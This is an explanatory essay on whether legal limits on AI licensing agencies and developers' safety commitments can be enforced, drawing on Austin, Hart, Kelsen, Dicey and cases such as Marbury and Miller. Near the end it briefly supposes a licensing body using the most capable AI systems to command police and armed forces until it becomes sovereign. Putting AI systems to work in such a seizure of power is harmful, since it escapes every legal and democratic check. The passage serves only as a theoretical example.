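# Whether written limits on AI regulators and AI developers' governance commitments can be legally enforced

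## What makes a written limit legally enforceable

A written limit is legally enforceable when someone can take the body that breaks it to court and obtain an order against it. Many written limits are not enforceable. Judges decline to apply some constitutional provisions, and companies publish promises that no outsider can hold them to. In AI governance, the question applies to limits on governments that decide which AI models companies may build or release, and to the rules companies publish for their own conduct.

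The central government institution is a licensing body, a public authority whose permission a developer needs, by law or in practice, to develop or release an AI model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) sketched an American version that draws on three existing agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from early research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Mark and Scher found that no agency had general power to restrict advanced AI models, and concluded that Congress would have to grant it clearly. The limits on a licensing body can be set in a constitution, a statute, an executive order (a president's written instruction to the executive branch)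 or the agency's own rules.

Developers' governance commitments are written undertakings about their mission, who controls them, or how they will handle dangerous models. Some are in a charter, the founding document that sets out an organisation's purposes and powers. Others take the form of a trust, a contract, a public pledge or a safety framework, which is a published document on how the developer will assess and handle severe risks from its models. Safety frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which the company applies certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

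### Law, enforcement and obedience

People often confuse three questions: whether a limit is law, whether a court will apply it, and whether the body under the limit obeys it. This is easy to do with the word "constitutional", which can mean several things. Primus, a US constitutional scholar, lists among its possible meanings that ordinary legislation cannot change a rule and that courts can enforce it. Theorists disagree about how such properties relate.

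Whether a limit is law depends on its legal system. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin denied that anyone could legally limit a sovereign. His later critic H. L. A. Hart held that a rule is law if it meets the tests that the system's officials accept for identifying law. Hart called those tests the rule of recognition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains. A rule can meet these tests even if no judge will hear a case about it.

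A clear example is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), a challenge to a partisan gerrymander, which is an electoral map drawn to favour one party. All nine justices agreed that some gerrymanders violate the Constitution (Fallon 2005). Justice Scalia's plurality opinion nevertheless rejected every proposed test for identifying the unlawful maps, mostly because the tests seemed too vague. The plurality thought none of them was worth the delay and partisan anger that judicial involvement would bring. In *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Court later barred federal courts from hearing partisan gerrymandering claims. Fallon (2020), in *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum*, called this step both unusual and controversial.

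Bradley and Morrison (2013), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, argue that a limit can be law even if no court will apply it. Courts and scholars, they note, commonly accept that a constitutional rule remains law beyond the point at which judges stop enforcing it. They add that the chance of a lawsuit is seldom zero, since judges may enter a field they have long avoided if a president stretches the accepted rules far enough. Their position also fits how officials work. A government lawyer who advises on whether an agency may refuse a licence has to answer before any judge sees the file. A legal limit is therefore one that belongs to the law of a legal system, whether or not anyone suffers for breaking it. Elections, public pressure, rivals and reputation can also restrain a body, but where they work alone, with no legal remedy for a breach, the restraint is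 a political check.

Whether officials obey a limit is a separate question from whether it is legally enforceable. The Bush administration disagreed with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that part of the Geneva Conventions covered the war on terror, but quickly accepted it. In 2011, with no court involved, some commentators urged President Obama to borrow beyond Congress's debt ceiling. He did not, and Bradley and Morrison cannot tell whether the law held him back or whether politics would have led him to the same decision. Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence that a legal limit affected the decision.

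### The six conditions of enforcement

For a limit to take effect through a court, six conditions must hold together.

1. The limit has legal status, which means that it belongs to the law of the system in which someone wants to enforce it. In 2016 the UK Parliament wrote into statute the Sewel convention, under which it does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent, yet the UK Supreme Court held in the *Miller* case of 2017 that courts could not enforce it.
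2. Its terms are definite enough for a judge to tell breach from compliance. A promise to develop advanced AI "for the public benefit when applicable", which Elon Musk tried to enforce against OpenAI, leaves the company's own board to decide when it applies, as the legal scholar Tallarita noted.
3. The body under the limit has no power to withdraw it at will. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted only until his successor revoked it in January 2025.
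4. Someone has standing, the legal right of a particular person to bring a particular claim to court. A member of the public who thinks that a nonprofit's directors have abandoned its mission can seldom sue them, because typically only state attorneys general can enforce those directors' duties.
5. A forum has jurisdiction, meaning that some court or tribunal has the legal power to decide this kind of dispute. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the US Supreme Court found that William Marbury had a right to the public office he claimed, and then turned him away because it had no jurisdiction over his suit.
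6. The court can give a remedy, such as damages or an order to act, and the losing side obeys it. If a court orders an agency to reopen an application and the agency leaves the file in a drawer, the applicant has won nothing.

In *Marbury*, which Open Casebook's *The Judiciary* reprints, the Court quoted the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who called it a general rule that "where there is a legal right, there is also a legal remedy". The decision is hard to reconcile with that maxim, which is too hopeful as a description of the law. A legal right can lack a remedy when any of the conditions after legal status is not met.

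The Sewel ruling shows anyone drafting limits for an AI agency that courts may not enforce a limit even when it is written into a statute. A constitutional convention is a rule of political conduct that officials treat as obligatory but courts do not enforce, and the judges described themselves as "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions". Parliament had used the words "it is recognised" and "will not normally", and the judges reasoned that it would have chosen other words if it had wanted courts to apply the rule.

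### Who can change the limit

Written instruments differ most in how easily the bodies they govern can change them. For each kind of body, the table lists the instruments from hardest to easiest to change.

| Body under the limit | Instrument | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Constitution | In the US, normally two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states |
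| Licensing body | Statute | A new act of the legislature |
| Licensing body | Agency regulation | The agency's own decision, usually after it has published a draft and considered comments |
| Licensing body | Executive order | The president's signature |
| Licensing body | Agency guidance or handbook | The agency's own decision, with reasons if someone challenges it |
| Developer | Trust | Whatever the trust's terms allow; failing that, often a court's approval |
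| Developer | Contract | The other party's consent, unless the terms reserve a right to change them |
| Developer | Charter | Usually a vote of the directors and, in a company, the shareholders |
| Developer | Safety framework | The company's own decision |
| Developer | Public pledge | A new statement or an edited web page |

An agency cannot alter an executive order, so for the agency it resembles a statute. But the president can revoke the order in a day, which makes it a poor limit on the executive branch as a whole. Regulations change more slowly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that under the Congressional Review Act an agency must submit a rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect.

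Guidance changes more easily, often when the presidency changes hands. A *Memorandum & Order* by the federal judge Eric Komitee (2026) describes one such reversal. In 2025 the US immigration service rescinded a 2022 policy that had given substantial benefits to certain young immigrants, some of whom sued. In June 2026, however, a federal court in Washington ruling on clean-energy tax credits held that an agency may abandon settled guidance only if it explains the change and takes account of people who relied on the old version, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026).

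An agency may also have to follow its own rules until it changes them. US lawyers call this the *Accardi* doctrine. Mastrodimos (2023) studied the deadlines that agencies set for themselves in regulations and says that agencies sometimes want to bind themselves, because a deadline can make a policy harder for the next administration to undo and gives companies notice that the agency means to act. Most courts enforce such deadlines, although Mastrodimos argues that Supreme Court precedent does not support using *Accardi* to do so.

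The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, required the FAA to follow an internal handbook. An airline had reported that one of its pilots refused a drug test, and the FAA accepted the report without reviewing it. The judges read the handbook as requiring a review, partly because leaving such decisions wholly to private employers would have raised serious constitutional concerns. Because the ruling relied partly on those concerns, it is a weaker precedent for manuals in general. It still puts an agency's internal handbook in a stronger legal position than most companies' published safety policies.

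A developer that rewrites its safety framework faces no comparable review, apart from what newer AI statutes require. The version history of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the company made each change itself.

### A statute and a web page

Suppose a legislature creates a licensing body that may refuse a licence for an AI model only because of three listed risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over the model. The body refuses one company a licence because its model would put too many people out of work. Suppose also that another company has promised on its website to pause training if a model reaches "Danger Level 4", but keeps training a model that its own tests place at that level.

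The statute plainly has legal status, but the web page is harder to classify. In US law a contract generally needs an exchange, and someone who only reads a web page has given the company nothing in return for its promise. Even though Musk had provided startup funding to OpenAI, Tallarita found it unclear whether the "founding agreement" in Musk's lawsuit was a real contract. Consumer-protection law may give a published promise legal force, though publishing it is not enough by itself.

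The statute's terms are definite enough for this case. Unemployment is not on the list, so a judge needs no view about the dangers of AI to find the refusal unlawful. Had the licensing body cited loss of human control, the judge would have had to decide how much evidence the body needed, and a fourth item such as "any other risk the agency considers relevant" would have left little to enforce. Danger Level 4 would be harder to enforce than any of these unless the company has specified a test for it. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. More powerful models were available before the longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic says it applied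 the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution. A less careful company could use the same uncertainty to deny that it had reached the threshold.

The licensing body must ask the legislature to add unemployment to its list, but the company can withdraw its promise on its own at any time. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

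Many people had taken the promise as binding. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast. But Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the earlier text would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to think an honest revision was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. These points bear on whether the company acted well, but they gave no one a right to stop the revision.

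The company that lost its licence can easily show standing, because the refusal harmed it directly. A citizen who fears what the other company is training shares that fear with everyone else, and US federal courts generally require a more particular injury. The two cases also differ on jurisdiction. Courts routinely review agency decisions, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, finds no forum in which AI developers must justify their safety decisions. A court could hear a contract claim about the web page if there were a contract.

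The remedy against the licensing body would probably be modest. AviationPros' *FAA Must Follow Its Own Rules* reported that the judges in the FAA case sent the matter back for the agency to "follow its own procedures", without deciding whether the pilot had refused the test. The licence applicant could likewise expect a fresh decision, and the licensing body might refuse again on one of the three listed grounds if it had the evidence. There would be no court order against the company with the web page, but it would face angry employees and bad press, and perhaps new attention from legislators.

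The company could change most of these answers without changing what it promises. It could put the pause into a signed contract with a large customer and name an outside laboratory whose test determines when a model has reached Level 4. The customer would then have standing, a court could hear the claim, and the company could not withdraw without the customer's agreement. The remedy would still be uncertain, since a judge might award damages and let the training continue. Such a contract also could not cover everything that bears on safety. Tallarita argues that no contract can settle in advance which chief executive a board should hire or how it should balance business against social needs, and that a contract restricting the board too tightly might itself be invalid.

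## Austin's argument that a sovereign cannot be legally limited

A contract can bind an AI company because a court has authority over the company and can order it to pay or perform. Austin argued in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) that nothing comparable can bind a sovereign, which he defined as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else. If he was right, the highest authority in a state is always legally free to discard the limits on its power over AI, whatever the constitution says. His work had become a staple of English legal education by the late nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*.

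### Commands, sanctions and the sovereign

Austin's argument starts from his definition of a command. One person commands another by expressing a wish while being able and willing to harm the other for ignoring it. Austin called the threatened harm a sanction and liability to it a duty. The harm may be slight and unlikely, but a reward does not count as a sanction. A government that pays developers to run safety tests therefore gives them a motive to run the tests but does not impose a duty in Austin's sense.

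Austin counts a command as a law only if it covers a class of acts. If Parliament bans the export of corn, it makes a law, but if it only stops the corn now in port from leaving, it issues a particular command. By the same test, a statute that requires licences for large AI models is a law, while a licensing body that refuses one application issues a particular command.

A general command backed by a sanction is not always law. Miura's *Re-examining Austin's Command Theory* gives the example of senior staff who require their colleagues to submit yearly health reports and treat badly anyone who refuses. No one would call this requirement law. Austin excluded such cases by requiring that law come from a sovereign, and he defined sovereignty by habitual obedience. The French government obeyed the allied armies that occupied France in 1815, but Austin thought it remained sovereign because the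 obedience was brief. A viceroy is not sovereign even if a whole province obeys him every day, because he habitually obeys the ruler who sent him.

The argument against legal limits then runs as follows.

1. Every positive law, Austin's name for law in the strict sense, is a direct or indirect command of a sovereign to people under its rule.
2. A legal duty on the sovereign would have to come either from the sovereign itself or from someone above it.
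3. It cannot come from the sovereign itself. Someone who sets himself a rule has only adopted a guide to his own conduct, and he can drop it at pleasure without facing a sanction.
4. It cannot come from someone above, because a ruler in the habit of obeying a superior is not sovereign.
5. The sovereign therefore has no legal duties.

Austin wrote, "Supreme power limited by positive law, is a flat contradiction in terms." The steps of his argument follow from one another, but Miura's reconstruction shows that the conclusion comes from the definition of a sovereign more than from the idea of law as command. Much therefore depends on whether every legal system has such a sovereign, and Austin argued that it must. If a superior limited the supposed sovereign, that superior would itself be free of legal limits unless someone higher limited it too, and the series would have to stop somewhere.

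Austin accepted that institutions can instead limit each other in a circle, so that none of them is supreme, but he denied that this leaves a state without a sovereign. He held that sovereignty in the Britain of his day belonged jointly to the king, the lords and the voters who elected the House of Commons. Parliament could pass an act to punish a king who claimed that his proclamations had the force of statute. Even without such an act, the proclamations would bind no one, and officials who enforced them would be liable in court. Austin could therefore recognise legal limits on each part of a sovereign body, but not on the body as a whole.

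### Positive morality

The restraints on the sovereign body as a whole belong to what Austin called positive morality, the rules that people in fact hold one another to, whether good or bad, without a sovereign's command. He included in this class the code of honour among gentlemen, international law, and constitutional law so far as it concerns the sovereign.

Austin gave the example of the terms of union between England and Scotland, which declared that Parliament would never abolish either country's established church. He thought that abolition would be immoral while most people loved and respected those churches, but it could not be illegal. He also discussed the Salic law, a traditional rule that fixed who inherited the French throne. A king who left the crown to his only daughter would have acted unconstitutionally, but in Austin's view his order would still have been legally valid,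 and subjects who resisted it would have broken the law.

Positive morality can restrain a ruler strongly. Austin noted that a monarch has to fear the anger of the multitude, whose combined strength exceeds his own. Turégano Mansilla argues in *Reconstructing Austin's Intuitions* (2013) that Austin also needed positive morality to identify valid law at all, since its rules settle who holds sovereign power. On her reading, he believed that a stable society rests on a shared attachment to authority as well as on outward habits of obedience. This reading makes his theory less crude than its summary suggests, but it also means that the rules at the base of a legal system are not themselves law.

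### Hobbes and Bentham

The core of the argument is much older than Austin. In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes reasoned that a sovereign can free himself from any law that troubles him by repealing it, and is therefore already free of it: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Hobbes also thought it wrong for a sovereign to accept such a limit, because a ruler who admitted to being subject to the civil law would abandon the means of doing what his office requires.

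The point about repeal is weaker than it looks, because the power to repeal a rule frees a body from it only if the body can also ignore the rule in the meantime. On Austin's account, a sovereign can do so because no one above it can impose a sanction. Under the *Accardi* doctrine, however, US agencies must follow their own rules until they repeal them.

Jeremy Bentham, whose legal theory Austin adapted, thought an agreement could limit supreme power. *A Fragment on Government* (1776) holds that a supreme body's authority has no definite bounds unless an express agreement sets them. Bentham made this exception with federations in mind. If no agreement could limit supreme power, he thought, it would follow that the German Empire, the Dutch provinces and the Swiss cantons had no government. He traced a ruler's power to the people's disposition to obey, and people may be disposed to obey only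 up to an agreed point.

Austin allowed no such exception. He argued that an agreement creates a legal duty only because some law attaches the duty to it. A founding agreement between a sovereign and its people would therefore need a higher lawmaker to make it legally binding on the sovereign. Bentham and Austin were partly answering different questions. Bentham was describing how far a ruler's power extends, while Austin asked whether a tribunal's order against the ruler could rest on anything the ruler could not revoke.

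### Where sovereignty lies in the United States

Federations were a problem for Austin too, because no one in them seems to hold unlimited power. He called Congress and the president together "merely a subject minister" of a higher body. He thought that no single state was sovereign either, and that sovereignty belonged to the states' governments as one combined body. He defined a state's government as the citizens who elect its legislature. His evidence was Article V of the Constitution, which leaves final approval of amendments to the states.

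It follows that the Constitution's limits on Congress are law in Austin's strict sense. He said that courts in a federation are "empowered and bound to disobey" when the general government exceeds its powers. He also said that because New York's citizens had set the state constitution directly, its courts would treat a conflicting statute as invalid, much as English courts checked whether a local corporation had the power to make a by-law.

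The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Austin has to treat constitutional limits on the legislature as positive morality rather than law, which fits American practice badly. The objection applies to Britain, where Austin took the legislature to be sovereign, but not to Congress. In the United States, his argument denies legal force only to limits on the body that can amend the Constitution. For example, Article V provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. On Austin's reasoning, the combined body of states would break no law by overriding that guarantee.

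A better objection in the same encyclopedia is that US voters seem to hold the ultimate political authority but have no immediate power to coerce anyone. Austin's American sovereign never fines or jails a lawbreaker, and it has adopted only 27 amendments since 1789. It is hard to see how Americans could be in the habit of obeying a body that so rarely commands anything. The body can also act only by following Article V, so identifying the sovereign requires a rule. H. L. A. Hart later used this difficulty to argue against the whole theory.

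### Dicey and Sidgwick

The Oxford lawyer A. V. Dicey made Austin's distinction easier to use, because his test is whether courts enforce a rule, and applying it does not require identifying a sovereign first. In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), he called the rules that courts enforce the law of the constitution and separated them from conventions, such as the rule that the monarch must assent to a bill passed by both houses of Parliament. The UK Supreme Court drew the same line in *Miller* when it declined to enforce the Sewel convention.

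Dicey also disagreed with Austin about Britain's voters. He placed legal sovereignty in Parliament alone because judges apply acts of Parliament regardless of what the electorate wants, even though voters may be politically supreme.

His explanation of why officials keep to conventions is useful for designing an AI agency. A government that broke the convention of summoning Parliament every year would soon break the law too, because the act authorising army discipline lapsed unless Parliament renewed it annually. A legislature could similarly make a licensing body's powers expire unless it renewed them. Officials who then stopped answering to the legislature would, within a year or two, be refusing licences without legal authority, and a court could rule that they were.

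The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought Austin's doctrine was rather unimportant. He observed that no one still held Hobbes's view in its pure form, and that Austin never denied that a ruler could break an understanding with his subjects so badly that rebellion became morally right. In Sidgwick's view, the doctrine claimed only that a sovereign's own courts will not punish him for unconstitutional conduct while he is still sovereign.

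He was right that the doctrine doesn't determine what a sovereign ought to do or what subjects may do in response. But his summary leaves out legal validity. Austin held that a sovereign's unconstitutional law still binds the people it governs, as the case of the French succession shows. If a sovereign legislature solemnly promises never to require licences for small AI models and then requires them, a developer who ignores the requirement commits an offence, and the broken promise is no defence. That liability matters more to the developer than whether anyone can punish the legislature.

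### Why a licensing body is not a sovereign

Under Austin's argument, an ordinary AI licensing body can be legally limited. Like the viceroy, it may be obeyed every day by everyone in its field, but it habitually obeys the legislature that created it. Austin wrote of a very similar case that if Parliament creates an office and obliges the holder to perform certain services, it has made a law, even though the law binds only one person. In a later lecture that Turégano Mansilla quotes, he counted laws that fix the powers and duties of officials "subordinate to the sovereign government" as positive laws. A statute that lets a licensing body refuse licences on three listed grounds is a law of this kind.

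The sanction is harder to identify, since such statutes rarely threaten an agency with punishment. Austin called a law without a sanction an imperfect law and thought it no better than advice. But he also believed that English courts supply a sanction when a statute omits one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he elsewhere treated nullity, the loss of an act's legal effect, as a sanction. If a court sets aside the licensing body's unlawful refusal, the refusal loses its legal effect, which seems to be enough to count as a sanction.

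If no court could review the licensing body and no one could punish its officials, Austin would have to say that the limits in its statute were only advice. Bradley and Morrison, by contrast, think that a limit can be law even if no judge will apply it.

His argument does apply to the legislature that writes the statute. The UK Parliament could list the three grounds for refusal and add that no later Parliament may create a fourth. On Austin's view, and on Dicey's, a later Parliament could create one anyway. Congress, unlike Parliament, is bound by a written constitution. A constitutional amendment that allowed only those three grounds would legally limit Congress, but if the limit were in an ordinary statute, Congress could override it by passing another.

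A licensing body that several countries set up by treaty would raise the question again. Austin regarded the German Confederation of his time as a permanent alliance of sovereign states. Its resolutions had legal effect in each state only through laws made by that state's government. He would presumably say the same about an international AI agency whose members kept the power to refuse its decisions. If the members together could enforce those decisions against any one of them, he would conclude that they had become a single federal state. European Union law fits neither description well, because national courts apply it even though each member state can leave.

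Austin's test for sovereignty is factual, so a subordinate body could in principle become sovereign. A licensing body, for example, might gain control of the most capable AI systems and use them to direct the police and the armed forces until the public and the legislature habitually obeyed it. Even if its founding statute had never been repealed, no one could impose a sanction on it any longer, and Austin would have to reclassify the statute's limits as positive morality. Defying one court order would not make the body sovereign, just as a short occupation did not end French sovereignty.

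The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more ordinary way for an official to escape legal limits. A president might ignore statutes, the Constitution and treaties while the public and other officials lacked the will or the means to stop him. The encyclopedia reports that some people believe this has recently happened. Austin's theory can describe the result, but it doesn't help prevent it. An agency has to be kept subordinate before then, while its officials still depend on the legislature for money and on the courts to give their orders force.

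### A board that can rewrite its own rule

Hobbes's maxim appears to fit companies well. If a board resolves to pause training when a model reaches a certain danger level, but can rescind the resolution at its next meeting, the board is bound only to itself. Anthropic's original promise to pause was of this type. Austin would have called it a principle the company had adopted as a guide. If employees and the public condemn a company for breaking such a promise, the promise also has the support of positive morality, which is roughly what people mean when they call an AI pledge "morally binding".

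The resolution can still bind individuals. Austin held that private rules count as positive law when their makers use powers the law has given them. Company law gives a board authority over the chief executive, so an executive who disobeyed an order not to train past the danger level could face legal consequences. The board can also bind a single director in some ways, but only the board acting as a whole can release itself from the resolution.

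But a board, unlike a sovereign, has courts and a legislature above it, and they can attach a legal duty to its promises. If the company puts the pause into its charter, and changing the charter takes a shareholder vote, the directors can no longer drop the rule alone. How much this adds depends on who owns the shares. It adds little where one founder controls both the board and most of the votes, because the same person then makes both decisions. A safety committee that the board appoints and can dissolve is a still weaker limit. Hobbes said that anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him, but the board could dismiss a committee that was meant to judge it.

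Dicey pointed out that a sovereign who cannot limit his power while keeping it can still give it away, as an autocrat does by abdicating. Similarly, as far as company law allows directors to part with their powers, a board could give an outside body the final decision on whether a dangerous training run goes ahead, on terms the board has no right to revoke. This would really limit the directors, but the power to approve the run would still exist, and the company would need some way to hold the outside body to those terms.

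## Replies from Hart and later legal theorists

Austin's argument depends on the factual claim that every legal system has a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this claim is false. If he was right, a legislature's power over AI can have legal limits even though no one above the legislature imposes them.

### What habits of obedience leave out

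In *Sovereign and Subject*, the book's fourth chapter, Hart imagines an absolute monarch, Rex, whose people have obeyed him for many years. Rex dies and his son, Rex II, gives his first order. On Austin's theory, the order is not yet law because nobody is in the habit of obeying Rex II, so every succession would open a gap in which no one could legislate. Real legal systems avoid this gap. The son's first order is law because people accepted, during his father's lifetime, a rule that gives the eldest son the right to legislate. It would be law even if Rex II died before anyone could obey him.

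One way to defend Austin is to say that people obey the office of king rather than the man, so their habit of obedience passes to his son with the crown. Teaching notes from Pomona College credit this idea to two students and call such defences inventive, but conclude that they support Hart's argument, since an office exists only because rules establish who holds it.

Old laws raise the opposite problem, because they remain in force when no one habitually obeys the sovereign who made them. In 1944, for example, an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes in violation of the Witchcraft Act 1735, which was passed under George II. Hobbes argued, as Bentham and Austin later did, that the present sovereign tacitly commands any old law it leaves in place. Hart replied that courts treat a Victorian statute as law before any case arises under it. He added that they distinguish a Victorian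 statute that still stands from one that Parliament repealed under Edward VII, although the present sovereign has given no order about either. For the same reason, a statute that created an AI licensing body would still limit that body after every legislator who voted for the statute had died.

These cases led Hart to separate habits from rules. People who go to the cinema every Saturday share a habit, and nobody criticises someone who stays at home. Chess players who all move the queen the same way follow a rule, because they criticise anyone who moves it differently and think the criticism justified. Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of a rule. If a lawmaker's authority rests on a rule of this kind, Hart saw no reason why the laws should not apply to the lawmaker who made them.

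### Limits as a lack of power

Austin assumed that a legal limit on a sovereign would have to be a duty, and that a duty needs a superior to impose it. Hart rejected the first assumption. Suppose everyone in Rex's kingdom accepts that no law of his is valid if it provides for imprisonment without trial. Rex "cannot" make such a law because he lacks the legal power, whereas a cyclist who "cannot" ride on the pavement is able to do it but has a duty not to. If Rex signs such a law anyway, he disobeys nobody, but what he signed is not law and the courts will ignore it. Hart called this kind of limit a disability, and it requires neither a superior nor a punishment.

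Austin sometimes counted nullity, or legal invalidity, as a sanction, so he could answer that invalidity is Rex's punishment. Hart objected elsewhere in the book that invalidity and punishment work differently. A legislature can remove the penalty for theft and keep the ban, but if it lets a will take effect without witnesses, nothing remains of the rule that a will needs two witnesses.

Hart also distinguished supreme power from unlimited power, which Austin had treated as the same thing. Rex is supreme if his laws override every other rule in the kingdom, but his power is still limited if the constitution bars him from legislating on certain subjects. Congress is in roughly this position among American lawmakers.

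An AI licensing body that refuses a licence on a ground outside its statute resembles Rex with his void order. The refusal lacks legal effect even if nobody punishes the body's officials. But disabilities work only against acts that depend on legal effect, such as a refusal or a fine. If the agency leaves an application unanswered, there is no decision for a court to set aside. If its staff pass a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rival, declaring the transfer invalid will not bring them back. A statute has to deal with such conduct by imposing duties backed by court orders or penalties.

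A legal disability may also exist without a court that can declare it. Hart noted that Swiss courts had no jurisdiction to review federal statutes, even those that plainly conflicted with the constitution.

### Voters as the sovereign

Austin could account for a legally limited legislature by treating the electorate as the sovereign. Hart thought this abandoned the theory. Where nearly every adult can vote, it implies that the bulk of society habitually obeys itself. Austin's defender can reply that people give orders as voters and obey as private citizens, but we can identify when people are acting as voters only by rules about who may vote and how. Those rules cannot be the electorate's orders, because the electorate does not exist without them.

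It is also hard to believe that American voters tacitly command every constitutional limit they leave in place. Amending the Constitution is so complicated that a failure to amend it may show little more than what Hart called the electorate's "ignorance and indifference". The guarantee of states' equal votes in the Senate is a further problem for this view because it limits the amending body itself. Hart rejected the reply that society as a whole has tacitly ordered this limit by not rebelling against it, because that would make rebellion a way of legislating.

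### The rule of recognition

Hart replaced the sovereign with the rule of recognition, the practice by which officials identify what counts as law. In a later chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he explains it by asking why a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid. A minister's order authorised the by-law, a statute authorised the minister to make the order, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain stops at this last rule, and Hart thought it as pointless to ask whether the rule is valid as to ask whether the metre bar in Paris, then the ultimate test of metric length, was itself correct. Judges and other officials use the rule, and anyone can check whether they do.

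If an American agency refused a licence, the chain would run from that decision to the agency's regulation, then to an act of Congress and then to the Constitution. The Constitution is the supreme test of law because judges, legislators and officials treat it that way.

According to Hart, a legal system exists when citizens generally obey its rules, from whatever motive, and officials accept the rule of recognition as a shared standard for criticising their own and each other's decisions. Most citizens do not need to know anything about the tests of legal validity. Hart admitted that a society where only officials accepted the law might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he still counted it as a legal system.

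The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases an objection to Hart on this admission. Hart had complained that Austin's sovereign is like a gunman, who can force a victim to hand over money but cannot give her an obligation to do so. A gunman's sincere belief that he is entitled to the money does not create that obligation either, and officials' belief in their own authority seems no better at creating obligations for other people. This is a serious problem for any claim that citizens ought to obey. It is less of a problem for Hart's account of limits on officials, because that account relies on acceptance by the officials themselves.

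Officials can, however, stop accepting a rule. If a few judges ignored the constitution, the rest would criticise them and the limit would survive. Hart thought that if judges no longer shared any test of validity, citizens would eventually face contradictory orders and there would no longer be a single legal system. He did not think anyone could say exactly when a legal system ends. During an enemy occupation, for instance, courts in exile may keep applying the old rules in the hope that the old government will return.

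If most American judges, agency lawyers and police officers came to follow the president's orders whether or not the Constitution allowed them, the Constitution's limits on AI licensing would no longer be law, although the text would be unchanged. The government would closely resemble Austin's picture of a ruler restrained only by positive morality. If officials settled on the rule that whatever the president orders is law, Hart would say that a new legal system had replaced the old one. Austin was therefore right that a limit cannot outlast all support for it. Hart corrected him by locating that support in a practice shared among many officials, which none of them can repeal alone.

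### Kelsen's basic norm

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen also traced each law to a higher one that authorises it, but he ended the chain with a basic norm that requires people to comply with the constitution. He held that lawyers who treat a constitution as binding must presuppose this norm, because facts about what officials do cannot show what anyone ought to do. Dyzenhaus, in *The Idea of a Constitution*, points out that the basic norm has the same content everywhere, whereas Hart's rule of recognition varies with the practice of each country's officials. Hart thought it misleading to speak of presupposed validity, because doing so obscures the fact that one can observe how courts identify law.

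Kelsen treats a parliament under a constitution much like an agency under a statute. Each uses delegated authority and acts ultra vires when it exceeds that authority. He even thought that states receive their authority from international law. On his view, limits on Congress and limits on an AI licensing body would be the same kind of limit at different levels, and neither would need a sovereign to command it.

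Kelsen reduced even substantive rights to questions of procedure. If a constitution protects free expression and a statute restricts it, the statute is invalid because the legislature did not use the procedure for amending the constitution. He also warned against writing words such as "freedom" into a constitution without giving them definite content, because that would give judges a power he called "altogether intolerable".

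Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, doubts that Hart's rule adds much to such an account. He argues that once a rule gives Parliament the power to change the law by a certain procedure, it already follows that others must treat the result as law. But the choice between Hart and Kelsen makes little difference to how long a limit lasts. Kelsen thought that jurists presuppose a basic norm only for a constitution that is largely effective, so his theory also gives no legal force to a constitution that officials have abandoned.

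### Whether a legislature can bind itself

Hobbes argued that nobody can bind himself, because he can always release himself. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart showed that this does not follow for a legislature by comparing two ideas of an omnipotent God. A God with "continuing" omnipotence has unlimited power at every moment and so can never reduce it, while a God with "self-embracing" omnipotence can do anything, including give up his omnipotence for good. Logic allows a legislature to have either kind of power, and the rule its officials accept determines which it has. Hart thought it clear that British officials accepted continuing sovereignty, under which Parliament cannot protect a statute from repeal.

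The Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes British law in the same way in *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023). It concludes that entrenchment would require the UK to replace parliamentary sovereignty with constitutional sovereignty. The country would have to make its constitution by something other than ordinary legislation, perhaps with a referendum.

Parliament might have more success restricting how later laws are passed than restricting what they contain. Lawyers call a procedural restriction a manner-and-form limit. For example, an act could require voters to approve any new ground for refusing an AI licence in a referendum, and require the same approval to repeal that rule. The act's supporters could say that Parliament has lost no power, because on this subject "Parliament" now includes the voters.

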